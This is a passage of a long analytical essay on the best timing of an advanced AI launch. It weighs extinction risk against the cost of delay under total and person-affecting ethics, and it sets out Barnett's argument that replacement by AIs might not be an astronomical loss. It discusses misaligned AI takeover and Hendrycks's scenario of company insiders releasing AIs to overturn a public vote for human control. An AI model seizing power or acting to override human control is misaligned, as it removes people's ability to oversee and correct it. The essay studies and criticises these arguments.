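If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the launch risk reaches about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, the wait is 30 years. With a background risk of 1% a year, the threshold rises to about 9% and the wait falls to eight years.

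At 0.1% a year, this background risk of extinction is five million times the yearly loss of galaxies to cosmic expansion, and cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would offset about ten years of delay. Even the risk from natural disasters alone might outweigh the loss of galaxies. Studies of large natural catastrophes and of how long mammalian species last put natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. If the true risk were close to that limit, the same one-point cut would offset roughly 8,700 years of delay.

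Even with no background risk, the model never recommends waiting ten million years. Suppose the only loss from delay is the galaxies that cosmic expansion puts out of reach, and safety work still removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk every year. Starting from 20%, humanity should wait until the risk is about two in a billion, which takes some 184 years. After that, another year's work reduces the risk by too little to make up for the galaxies lost that year. Reducing the risk by a full percentage point could justify a much longer delay, but by then far less than a percentage point remains.

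Under the model, a reckless launch can also be optimal. If safety work has stopped making progress, waiting only adds background risk, so the best launch date is today, however dangerous the system. The model assumes that only a launch can end the background risk, so without one humanity is certain to die out eventually. If better vaccines or arms-control treaties could reduce that risk instead, b would fall during the wait and waiting would become more attractive.

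Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century includes the risk from AI, so anyone who uses it for b, the background risk, counts the danger of the launch twice.

Individual governments may also use a higher b than humanity should, because a government can lose a war without everyone dying. If humanity's threshold is 1% and a threatened government's is 9%, a published safety technique that cuts launch risk from 12% to 8% could lead that government to launch at once, even though everyone would be safer if it waited.

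### Growing out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner extend the worry about background risk to technology in general. They suppose that each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. The total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the number of years spent there, summed over all levels. Moving through the levels faster means spending fewer years at each, which lowers the total even if the yearly risk rises for a while. Going back to the technology of 1924 might make next year safer, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

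In their illustrative simulation, the yearly risk is now 0.1% and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving all the dangers it creates. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same figures, freezing all technology for ten years would lower the chance by about 0.65 points, which the freeze would have to make up in some other way.

All this assumes that later technology is eventually safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might be. As people grow richer, another holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes more valuable because life is better, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can then rise at first and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve.

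The result depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption adds as much well-being to a rich life as to a poor one, and when γ is higher, it adds less to the rich one. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1. The simulation uses 1.5, a typical estimate in macroeconomics.

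Thorstad criticises an earlier version of the model, in which consumption drives the danger. He objects that technology drives it, as the 2024 version now assumes. His other objection, which still applies, is that the curve appears when a planner chooses the best level of safety spending, whereas real countries would rather let one another pay to protect humanity. A commenter on the first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, adds that countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises a problem specific to AI, which is that later wealth may not produce the safety spending if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise the danger.

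The argument for speed is also weaker for AI than for technology as a whole. It is about speeding up everything that affects risk, whereas a pause in AI would slow one technology while work on vaccines, and perhaps on AI safety, continued. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective tools improve independently of the dangerous technology. Speeding up the dangerous technology alone can then reduce the probability of survival from a positive value to zero. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise suggests that a few years in which safety catches up on capability could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

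Launch risk also differs from the risk of living with nuclear weapons because it comes from taking a particular step, whereas the nuclear risk grows with every year the weapons exist. If running two dangerous experiments at once is exactly as risky as running them one after the other, the speed of progress doesn't affect the chance of catastrophe. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, slower progress is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed could help or hurt here, though they find that a good policy response can make it more likely to help. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly doubts that rushing through the dangerous period makes sense when the peak risk may be very high, as with AI.

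The revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technology. Only part of it applies to a pause in AI, which would prolong the yearly dangers that AI would have reduced.

### When progress brings the end closer

Ord's work on advancing progress supports the opposite conclusion, since a delay loses no value if it also postpones humanity's end. Forethought's essay distinguishes endings whose timing doesn't depend on the pace of progress, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the death of the sun, from those that may come sooner if progress is faster, such as nuclear war, resource depletion and slow institutional decay. In the second group, advancing progress by a year would bring better years sooner but leave humanity with one year fewer.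 Economic models usually leave out this loss because they assume that growth continues forever.

Both kinds of ending are plausible, so the expected cost of delay depends on their probabilities. Let w be the chance that an outside event sets the end, and let m be the value of a year of mature civilisation, measured in years like the present one. If the end is fixed, a year's delay exchanges a mature year for a present one and loses m − 1. If the end moves, the delay gains one present year. The expected loss is therefore

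w × (m − 1) − (1 − w) × 1 = w × m − 1

Delay is a net gain only if w, the probability of a fixed end, is smaller than 1/m, where m is the ratio of the settled population to the present one. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, a settled supercluster would hold about ten trillion times as many people as are alive now, so delay is a net loss even if the chance of a fixed end is one in a trillion. But the loss shrinks as w does. If w is one in ten, and the two kinds of future are otherwise equally valuable, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point offsets a delay about ten times as long as it would if a fixed end were certain.

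Ord seems to disagree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner about speeding up progress because they have different dangers in mind. If reaching a certain level of technology leads to a fatal invention, getting there faster only makes extinction happen sooner. A nuclear standoff carries a risk every year, so getting past it sooner lowers the total risk. Ord doesn't say which kind of danger will end humanity, and he is careful not to claim that progress is bad. He leaves open that progress may be better than permanent stagnation, and that some kinds of progress may be worth speeding up and others slowing down.

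### Unpredictable effects

The unpredictable side effects of a decision may be larger than anything in these calculations, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. In one of Thorstad's examples, a driver might run over the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent, and the government might have been a bad one. Delaying AI could likewise change which country leads in it, who wins an election, or whether a war starts.

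Side effects on extinction risk matter more when the yearly loss from delay is tiny. If a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the future's value, a side effect that raises the risk of extinction by one in a million causes an expected loss five thousand times as large. Nobody can forecast extinction risk to within one in a million.

When there is no more reason to expect harm than benefit, as with the driver, the two possibilities can reasonably be treated as cancelling out. Delay is a harder case because there are specific reasons to expect both harm and benefit. Extra time might allow better safety research, or it might let a reckless developer catch up, and it isn't obvious how large either effect would be.

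Longtermists have hoped that extinction would be an exception to cluelessness, since people can identify particular dangers now and act on them. Thorstad doubts this, arguing that if earlier calculations left out three important factors, they probably left out others too. The table above supports his worry, since a single assumption about what ends the dangerous period changes the permissible delay by a factor of about two million. But his argument weakens confidence in haste as much as confidence in delay, and it doesn't make all evidence worthless. A safety test that finds a serious fault is still a reason to wait, even if nobody can trace the effects of waiting over the next thousand years.

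### Tiny probabilities

Under expected value reasoning, a tiny chance of a vast benefit can outweigh a guaranteed benefit of ordinary size. Many people think this result is wrong, and philosophers call the willingness to accept it fanaticism. One proposed remedy is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities.

Ignoring very small probabilities can have a strange effect on the case for delay. Suppose a one-year pause lowers extinction risk by one in ten million, which is 500 times the reduction needed to make up for the galaxies lost. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would count this benefit as zero. They would still count the loss of a few galaxies, which is not improbable if humanity has a fair chance of settling space, so they would favor speed over the pause.

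A stronger objection is that a future can contain only a limited amount of value, so losing three galaxies hardly matters. The critic could instead argue that space settlement is too unlikely to count. Neither delay nor extinction would then cause an astronomical loss, and the decision would depend on the people who will live on Earth.

The objection is strongest against individual donors, whose money might change the risk of extinction by one in a billion. It is weaker against governments deciding whether to pause AI, if a pause would change the risk by whole percentage points. The chance of a long future also need not be tiny. Beckstead, cited in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

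Ignoring small probabilities also leads to bad decisions when many people do it. If 100,000 separate safety projects each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten million, together they lower it by one percentage point, but a funder who ignores small probabilities and judges the projects one at a time would reject them all.

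## Whether a future run by AI would count as lost

The calculations so far assign zero value to a launch that kills everyone, which assumes that nothing worthwhile could follow. That assumption fits an asteroid impact severe enough to end complex life, but it may not fit a disaster caused by AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) points out that AI systems able to destroy humanity would presumably keep running afterwards, and might build a civilisation that settles space in our place. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement".

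Barnett wants AI development to go faster. He accepts that AIs replacing humanity would be a disaster for the eight billion or so people now alive, but denies that it would be an astronomical one. On an impartial total view, it makes no difference whether humans or AIs live the good lives of the future. If AIs would live them, the loss to weigh against the lives AI could save is the death of the present population. He adds that any system that could exterminate humanity could also cure ageing. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one, because he expects nearly a billion people to die during the longer delay.

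In an earlier version of the argument, Barnett compares AIs replacing humans to one generation replacing another. Everyone now alive will die anyway, and people who don't yet exist will run the world. He sees no obvious reason, from an impartial standpoint, why AI successors would be much worse than human ones. He concludes that the usual longtermist case for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species, which a strict utilitarian has no reason to share. His still earlier post, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, assesses AIs that don't share human goals from three moral perspectives. Only one, which he finds uncompelling, clearly supports a long delay.

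Barnett says Bostrom's 2003 argument is about the elimination of all intelligent life, but an existential catastrophe can also be a drastic and permanent loss of potential. A worthless AI civilisation would be such a loss, even if it filled every galaxy within reach. The objection therefore depends on how much value an AI civilisation would contain.

### What the argument needs

Barnett doesn't set his argument out as a list, but someone who holds the total view should be nearly indifferent to replacement only if all of these are true:

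1. The AIs outlast humanity and settle space.
2. They are conscious, so that there is somebody whose life can go well.
3. Their lives do go well.
4. They pursue something of value, about as effectively as people would have.

The AIs might not outlast us. Toby Tremlett, a commenter on Barnett's post, suggests that somebody could use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone while AIs still depend on people to run the power plants. As with an asteroid strike, no AIs would then be left to replace us. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, guesses there's a 50% chance that AIs would have only brief episodes of mental life, which begin and end with particular goals, and he doubts that such minds would colonise anything. His doubt matters less for a deliberate takeover, since an AI that could plan and win one could probably plan beyond it.

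Barnett thinks sceptics about AI consciousness are confused, because he takes them to assume that biological material has a special quality that computers can't reproduce. Functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of, would agree with him. Bostrom would partly agree. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he wrote that running a mind on silicon instead of neurons seems to make no fundamental moral difference, but he worried that the machines that replaced us might be of the wrong kind.

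Bostrom imagines people copying their minds into computers. The copies find it cheaper to hire specialised modules for arithmetic, then for language, and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Copies that insist on doing everything themselves are driven out by more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be only modules and networks of modules, none of them conscious, much as a corporation has no feelings beyond those of its staff. The society would be immensely rich, but nobody in it would benefit. Bostrom later called such a world "A Disneyland with no children" in his book *Superintelligence*, a phrase quoted in Bradshaw (2019), *How worried should I be about a childless Disneyland?*

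Barnett's point about biological material doesn't resolve this worry, because a functionalist can believe that some programs would be conscious and still doubt that the most competitive ones would be. Bostrom, however, offers the scenario only as a possibility. It is a reason not to be certain that AI rulers would be conscious, but it doesn't support any particular probability.

Conscious AIs could also have bad lives. Bostrom describes a world in which competition has eliminated humour, love, games and everything else people enjoy for its own sake, leaving only repetitive work. He takes this seriously because digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could not gain resources that fast, so average income would fall towards subsistence.

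Both scenarios, however, begin with human minds in computers rather than an AI takeover. Unrestrained competition would spoil a human future too, so it makes an AI future worse than a human one only if people would restrain competition better than AI would. Bostrom thinks restraint might require a single decision-making power at the top of the world order. An AI that had seized full control might be such a power.

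### Whose values would survive

Critics of Barnett most often object that AIs would want the wrong things. AIs that kill everyone against their makers' wishes plainly don't share their makers' goals, and they might fill galaxies with something that neither they nor anyone else enjoys. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) lists misaligned takeover alongside human extinction as a future of roughly zero value. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less absolute, saying that even a takeover that left people alive would probably make the future much less good.

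Barnett asks whose values these critics have in mind. People disagree, and he suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see how arbitrary they sound. He also expects human data and training methods to shape the AIs that get built, so their goals would not be a random draw from all possible goals. His critics reply that our children share our genes and culture, which tie their values to ours far more reliably than training ties an AI's.

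Barnett cites the good behaviour of present models as evidence that training works. This may show that takeover is unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the value of the future after a takeover, because a takeover that killed everybody would mean that training had failed, at least in the systems that did it.

There is also some reason to think people would use the resources of space well. A reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* notes that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. Its writer expects this to increase, and adds that the kind of beings a civilisation creates may matter much more than the number. If so, a minority of people who think carefully about what is worth creating could account for most of the value of a human future. Barnett fairly complains that nobody has backed such claims with detailed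 evidence about the goals advanced AIs will have, but he hasn't produced any either.

### How close to a human future is close enough

All these doubts can enter the break-even formula as a single number, v, which is the expected value of a future run by AIs that took over, as a share of the expected value of a future that people control. A takeover would lose only a fraction 1 − v of the human future's expected value, all of which would be lost if an asteroid killed everyone.

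Suppose someone gives each of the four requirements an independent 90% chance of being met, and counts the future as equal to a human one if all four are met and worthless otherwise. Then v is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a takeover is about a third as bad as extinction by asteroid.

To see what this does to the case for delay, let h be the chance that people keep control if nobody delays. A delay of T years raises that chance by r, but removes a fraction T/L of whatever follows, whoever is in charge. It breaks even when

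(h + r + (1 − h − r) × v) × (1 − T/L) = h + (1 − h) × v

For a short delay and v below 1, this gives a break-even risk reduction, r, of at most about (T/L)/(1 − v). Here r refers to the risk of takeover, since that is the disaster AIs would survive. The result is the same as before when v is 0, but when v is 0.9 the delay has to reduce the risk by ten times as much.

If delay loses only the starlight that burns in the meantime, a ten-year delay still loses almost nothing. If the future lasts a billion years and human control is otherwise nearly certain, cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to ten million years multiplied by 1 − v, where v is the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of a human-run one. The ten-year delay for one percentage point that Barnett rejects breaks even only when v reaches 0.999999. David Denkenberger, replying to Barnett,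 says the two futures would have to match to within one part in a billion. The formula gives the same threshold for the most favourable delay possible, a single year that turns certain takeover into certain human control.

The result changes if humanity also faces a background risk that only a launch can end. Suppose this risk is 0.1% a year and would destroy any AI civilisation's prospects along with ours, while a successful launch or a takeover would end it. One percentage point is then worth only ten years multiplied by 1 − v. The launch risk at which waiting should stop also rises, from b/(k + b) to

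launch risk = b/((k + b) × (1 − v))

where b is the background risk and k is the rate of safety progress. The last column below starts from a launch risk of 20%, with safety work removing 10% of what remains each year.

| v | Delay worth one percentage point, starlight only | Delay worth one percentage point, 0.1% yearly background risk | Best wait with that background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million years | 10 years | 30 years |
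| 0.5 | 5 million years | 5 years | 23 years |
| 0.9 | 1 million years | 1 year | 7 years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years | 5 weeks | None |
| 0.999999 | 10 years | 5 minutes | None |

With this background risk, waiting stops being worthwhile at a v of about 0.95. Someone could reasonably hold that view of AI civilisation, but nobody could justify a figure of 0.999999. Barnett's objection is therefore weak against Bostrom's original ratio but strong when combined with a background risk that AI would remove.

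Barnett also says that if replacement isn't an astronomical loss, the decision is a matter of weighing eight billion deaths against the lives AI could save. On the total view, that doesn't follow. If v were exactly 1, every second of delay would still lose over ten trillion potential lives on Bostrom's cautious estimate, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. The deaths on either side would hardly affect the total, and the best policy would be to launch at once, however dangerous that was for us. Barnett's comparison therefore depends on a separate claim, that nobody can predict effects over billions of years well enough to act on them.

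### Uncertainty in both directions

Barnett argues that the uncertainty about the value of an AI future is symmetric. A 10% chance that it would be worthless lowers v to 0.9 if it would otherwise equal a human future, which seems enough to restore an enormous stake. But AIs might also create more value than people would, and a 10% chance of a future twice as good brings v back to 1. With so little evidence on either side, he would suspend judgement, and he sees no reason to treat delay as the default.

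Denkenberger is surely right that the two futures are very unlikely to be equal in value, but this shows only that the stakes are huge, not which future is better. An average can also exceed 1 when the most likely result is terrible. Someone who thinks AI rule has an 80% chance of being worthless and a 20% chance of being worth ten human futures has a v of 2, and on the total view should prefer a takeover.

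The uncertainty is less symmetric than Barnett suggests, for two reasons. First, AI lives might be bad on balance, which would make v negative and a takeover worse than an empty universe. Richardson mentions AIs that feel bursts of agony until they receive human approval. Second, people who have died can't reverse a takeover, but people who stay in control could later create happy AIs or even hand over to them, so the best AI futures are partly available through human control too.

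The value of this option depends on whether people would ever use it. Barnett warns that delay could entrench human rule even if AIs would do better. One essay in Forethought's newsletter already proposes handing control to philosophically reflective AIs, arguing that they would be more likely to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. A handover to AIs chosen for those qualities is very different from a takeover by AIs that escaped control, so the value of such a handover is no evidence that a takeover would also turn out well.

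### Whether a delay changes anything permanently

Barnett intends his other answer to hold for any value of v. He argues that even if AI rule would be worthless, a delay helps on an astronomical scale only if its effects last. If people are going to lose control eventually, preventing a takeover now extends human rule only for a very short time on a galactic timescale. He considers the claim that a delay would have a permanent and predictable effect extraordinarily strong, and thinks most people would reject such a claim about housing policy or a war.

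Denkenberger thinks eventual loss of control is likely, but he objects to treating it as certain. If the probability were 99%, or even 99.9999999%, he says, the stakes would still be astronomical. The break-even formula supports the first figure, but it supports the second only if AI rule would be almost worthless. Let c be the chance that human control, once preserved, lasts, and count the future as worth v if it doesn't. Preventing a takeover now then gains c × (1 − v), while a delay loses a share of a future worth v + c × (1 − v). If starlight is the only loss and people are otherwise nearly certain to keep control at first, one percentage point is worth about ten million years multiplied by

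c × (1 − v)/(v + c × (1 − v))

If c is 1% and v is 0.5, that is about 100,000 years. If c is one in a billion and v is still 0.5, it is less than four days. The number of lives at stake would still be vast, but a week's delay would also lose a vast number. If v is 0, the answer is ten million years however small c is, because a delay then loses value only if human control lasts.

A delay could also have a lasting effect even if people did not stay in charge forever. If it gave researchers time to make AIs kinder, and those AIs later took over, the whole AI-run future might be better. Barnett would want evidence that the improvement would last.

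Charlie Guthmann, another commenter on Barnett's post, thinks some outcomes are easier to predict than others. For example, someone told five million years ago that humans were coming could not have predicted much about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate them and that their numbers would fall. Guthmann also objects to claiming not to know the harms of AI while taking its medical benefits for granted. Barnett can reply that the benefits would arrive within decades, and that forecasts are better over that period, although this only makes the benefits more likely, not certain.

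### Hendrycks on impartial reasoning at AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, accepts much of this reasoning about what impartiality implies but considers it dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he warns that many people involved in AI development hold or lean towards total utilitarianism. If AIs could feel more pleasure than people for each watt of power, and could be far more numerous, a total utilitarian would have reason to give them everything. Hendrycks thinks AI could create a real "utility monster", an imaginary being of this kind that philosophers have long used as an objection to utilitarianism.

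He points to a distinction that Bostrom's former research centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, sometimes drew between "x-risk", meaning threats to intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs, and "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans in particular. If happy AIs replaced us, that would be a catastrophe in the "hx-risk" sense but hardly in the "x-risk" sense. Barnett uses the same distinction to argue that human extinction caused by AI would not be an astronomical loss, while Hendrycks treats it as a reason to reject the moral theory.

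Hendrycks also criticizes *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, which discusses a compromise that gives AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. On the total view, leaving humans that share sacrifices little, about as much value as a delay of 100,000 years if only starlight is lost. Hendrycks replies that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that utilitarians forced to choose would almost certainly choose the AIs. He does not mention Shulman and Bostrom's warning that a naive way of respecting digital minds' interests "could be disastrous for humanity".

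Hendrycks imagines the public voting to keep people in control of society. In his scenario, utilitarians at an AI company might think the vote locks in a worse future, and release AIs able to overturn it. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the US government should block it once AI research is sufficiently automated.

As evidence, Hendrycks cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. He also lists personal and professional ties between AI company staff and effective altruism. One researcher's estimate is weak evidence for a serious charge, and a person's marriage or former housemates are a poor basis for predicting what that person would do. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

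Total utilitarians should want a takeover only if they expect the AIs that seize power to be conscious, happy and well motivated, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. Even those who put v at 0.9 have strong reason to prevent a takeover. Hendrycks's warning applies to people who are confident that v is above 1, and a few such people could do great harm if they controlled the launch of an AI system.

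He proposes a different theory, Eigenism, in which each person's concern for others depends on how closely connected they are. A parent may then care more for a child than for a stranger, and humanity need not give way to blissful AIs. But people living millions of years from now are also barely connected to us, so the theory gives less weight to the human future that extinction would destroy. It would seem to give the most weight to people alive today and their near descendants, many of whom could die during a long delay.

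## Ethical views that count only people alive today

Bostrom wrote the fourth section of his 2003 paper for utilitarians who think our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist, not to people who merely could exist. His advice to them about delay depends on whether anyone now alive might live to benefit from advanced technology.

### Forty years each, or far more

If nobody alive today will benefit from space colonization, extinction would deprive each person of the rest of an ordinary life. Bostrom put this loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people then living, or 240 billion years of life. He thought this a large disaster, but in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing the risk of extinction would then be very important but would not outrank every other cause, so a donor would have to compare them in detail.

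Bostrom doubted that anyone could be so sure of missing out. Technological forecasts have a poor record, so he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our lifetimes below about 1%. It is harder to say how much the living would gain. Extra wealth does little for people who are already comfortable, and Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and much longer lives, whose value need not diminish in the same way. If every year counts equally, a 1% chance of a billion years of experience is worth ten million years, far more than the original 40.

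The prospect of very long lives makes both safety and speed matter more, because living people could miss out on such a life either through extinction or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom concludes that when speed and safety conflict, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh these two risks against each other.

A simple formula covers both cases and everything between them. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, quotes a figure of Bostrom's that 170,000 people die every day. That makes 62 million a year, or about 0.78% of the eight billion people alive. Suppose a successful launch would add G years to the life of everyone still living. A year's delay costs 0.78% of people those G years, while extinction costs everyone G years plus the 40 they would have had anyway. If a launch is otherwise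 nearly certain to succeed, the break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay is

0.78% × G/(40 + G)

The reduction in extinction risk needed to make up for a year's delay is zero if the technology adds nothing to living people's lives, about 0.16 percentage points if it adds ten years, 0.39 points if it adds 40, and 0.75 points if it adds a thousand. For someone who doesn't discount later years, it never exceeds 0.78 points, however long the new lives are, because a delay takes those lives only from the people who die during it. That maximum is still about 40 million times the reduction needed on the total view to make up for a year's loss of galaxies.

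### What survival is worth to the living

In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated the cost of reducing extinction risk in the first of Bostrom's cases, in which nobody gets an unusually long life. He took a population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person, or 247 billion years in total. This slightly underestimates the loss, since people who have already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a programme that costs a billion dollars a year and removes one hundredth of that risk. A year's spending then lowers that year's risk from 0.0001 to 0.000099.

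Multiplying single estimates of the inputs gives 247,000 years of life saved, at about $4,000 each. Lewis used ranges for his inputs instead. His model produced about 330,000 years of life saved and a cost per year of life between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is higher than $4,000 partly because averaging costs gives a lot of weight to cases where the money achieves little.

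At $9,200 per year of life, reducing extinction risk is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. Lewis concludes that people who give no weight to future generations should still consider it good value, though probably not the best. He calls the model's limitations "nigh-innumerable", and its weakest input is the estimate of how much the billion dollars would reduce the risk. If the programme were a tenth as effective, each year of life would cost ten times as much.

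Lewis mentions extremely long lives but leaves them out of his figures. A 1% chance of living an extra ten thousand years would add a hundred years to each person's expected loss from extinction and lower the mean cost to roughly $2,300. The same chance would also make the loss from delay large, so it strengthens the case for spending on safety more clearly than the case for waiting.

### Why later generations drop out

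Although Bostrom's formulation includes people who will come to exist, later generations mostly don't count for much in it, because different people would be born after an early launch than after a late one. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem, and Derek Parfit's treatment of it is the best known.

Teruji Thomas (2019) gives a simple example in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*. One act creates Eve, whose life will have a value of 1, and the other instead creates somebody else, whose life will have a value of 10. Eve can't complain about the first act, because under the second she would never have existed. Yet many people think the second act is better, for the same reason that it would be better to give Eve a life worth 10. Parfit held that creating a better-off person instead of Eve and giving Eve a better life should be treated alike.

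Thomas is unsure about this, and cites cases from the philosopher David Boonin that seem to count against it. If Eve is a horse, it does not seem wrong to create her to live a contented but modest life, even though a human with a better life could have existed instead.

A rushed launch might leave humanity alive but with bad institutions, so that people in 2300 are much worse off than the people who would have lived after a slower launch. On a strict person-affecting view, the people of 2300 have no grounds for complaint as long as their lives are worth living. Anyone who finds this hard to accept already gives future people some weight and has to decide how much.

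### Present people and necessary people

The strictest version of the view counts only people who exist at the moment of decision. Lewis points out that this shortens the time horizon. Spending a billion dollars on safety in 2028 achieves less than spending it in 2018, because some of the people who counted in 2018 have died and people born since then don't count. Similarly, among the people who count, making a launch in 2100 safer would mainly protect those who are small children today.

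Under this version, further waiting becomes harder to justify as a delay goes on, because the people who count grow older and no newborns join them. The share of them who die each year rises well above 0.78%, so risk must fall by more each year to justify the wait. The best launch date also depends on when the decision is made. A planner in 2060 would give full weight to people aged 20, who get none from today's planner because they are not yet born, and might well reject the date that today's planner had chosen.

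Another version counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. In Lewis's example, planting a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years seems to wrong its victims, though none of them has been born yet. Taken literally, this version adds few people to the count when the decision is about AI, because different policies would lead to different people being born (the non-identity problem). To add many, it has to compare the size of each generation rather than the identities of its members. If eight billion people will be alive in 2060 under either policy, then eight billion count, even if they are different people.

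Under this way of counting, newborns keep replacing the dead, so the loss from another year's delay stays at around 0.8 percentage points instead of rising. A launch that kills everyone in 2060 is as bad as one that kills the same number of people now. But this version still excludes all the people who would exist only if humanity survived, so it justifies far less delay than the total view does.

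### The asymmetry

Many people believe that it would be wrong to create someone whose life is sure to be miserable, but that nobody is obliged to create someone whose life is sure to be happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the Asymmetry. In a 2019 talk, Thomas explained its appeal by saying that a person with a miserable life has a complaint against whoever created them, while someone who would have been happy but was never created has no complaint against anybody.

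If only complaints count, extinction prevents a great harm, and the only loss is to people alive today. This is because any long future will contain some miserable people, all of whom would have a complaint, while extinction leaves no future people to complain. Thomas avoids this unwelcome result by holding that happy lives can justify a choice without requiring it. A future with many happy people and a few miserable ones is then permissible but not obligatory. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also denies that the Asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong.

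Thomas then considered whether creating happy people can justify a cost to people who already exist. In his example, Adam's life is worth 10 if he is alone, but if Eve and Cain are created, all three lives are worth 9. Creating Eve and Cain is wrong under "hard" versions of the Asymmetry, because Adam would be worse off, but permissible under "soft" versions. Thomas calls a version "wide" if it treats replacing one future person with a happier one much like making the same person happier, and "narrow" if it does not. He worked out a theory for each of the four combinations.

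He tests them on a choice about the long-term future. If nothing changes, humanity will probably have a great future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives. But there is a small chance of extinction, and an equal chance of a "drab" future with the same number of people, whose lives are barely worth living on average and in some cases bad. People alive today can either pay to remove the risk of extinction or pay the same amount to turn the drab future into a great one. The table applies his results to the choice between no delay and a delay that harms people alive today more than it helps them.

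| Version | Delay that only prevents extinction | Delay that prevents a drab future |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | Permitted, not required | Required |
| Wide and soft | Permitted, not required | Required |
| Narrow and hard | Wrong | Required |
| Wide and hard | Wrong | Required |

None of the four requires living people to make a net sacrifice to prevent extinction, as one would expect from the Asymmetry. The other column surprised Thomas more, because it means the far future can still outweigh the present. If one life in a hundred in the drab future is miserable, that future contains 10¹⁸ miserable lives. Lowering its probability by one in a billion prevents a billion of them in expectation, compared with the 62 million deaths during a year's delay.

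For people who accept the Asymmetry, reducing extinction risk by a percentage point has a very different value from reducing the risk of a lasting bad future by the same amount. A pause that only makes AI less likely to kill everyone is justified only if it benefits living people on balance, whereas making a miserable future less likely could be worth far more than living people lose by the pause.

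The second column depends on how good lives offset bad ones. In Thomas's preferred theories, the drab future's happy lives can't offset its miserable ones, because the great future has even more happiness and no misery. He also considers a narrow, hard theory in which each future's happy lives cancel its own miserable lives first. No miserable lives then count against the drab future, so the theory doesn't require people to change anything.

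Thomas's method for choosing among three or more options has also drawn criticism. In a comment on Pablo's (2019) post, *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, Stijn describes a case in which one person could either live alone with a welfare of 100 or suffer at −100 while a thousand others have lives barely worth living. Under a hard version, the first option is better. But if a third option is added, in which the one person has 400 and the thousand have nothing, Thomas's method switches to the option in which that person suffers. A hard version's verdict on a one-year pause might likewise depend on whether a ten-year pause was also possible.

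### What earlier generations would have risked

Bostrom's 2026 models of the best launch date count only existing people. One critic replied that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled humanity's survival on a very slim chance of immortality, and probably lost.

The arithmetic supports the critic if extra years keep their full value. Suppose the members of a medieval society have an average of 40 years left, and an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving them a billion years each but will otherwise kill everybody. The expected gain is a thousand years each, so a society that counted only its own members should go ahead. This view does not count it as a loss that everyone born since then would have been denied the chance to exist.

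A defender could say that no medieval potion had even a one-in-a-million chance of working, whereas there is evidence that AI could extend lives. A defender could also deny that a billion years of life is worth 25 million times as much as 40. If no lifespan is worth more than a thousand ordinary years, the society should refuse any gamble with less than a 4% chance of success. But it should still accept a gamble with a 5% chance of very long lives and a 95% chance of extinction. Most people would find that nearly as hard to accept, so the objection still applies in a weaker form.

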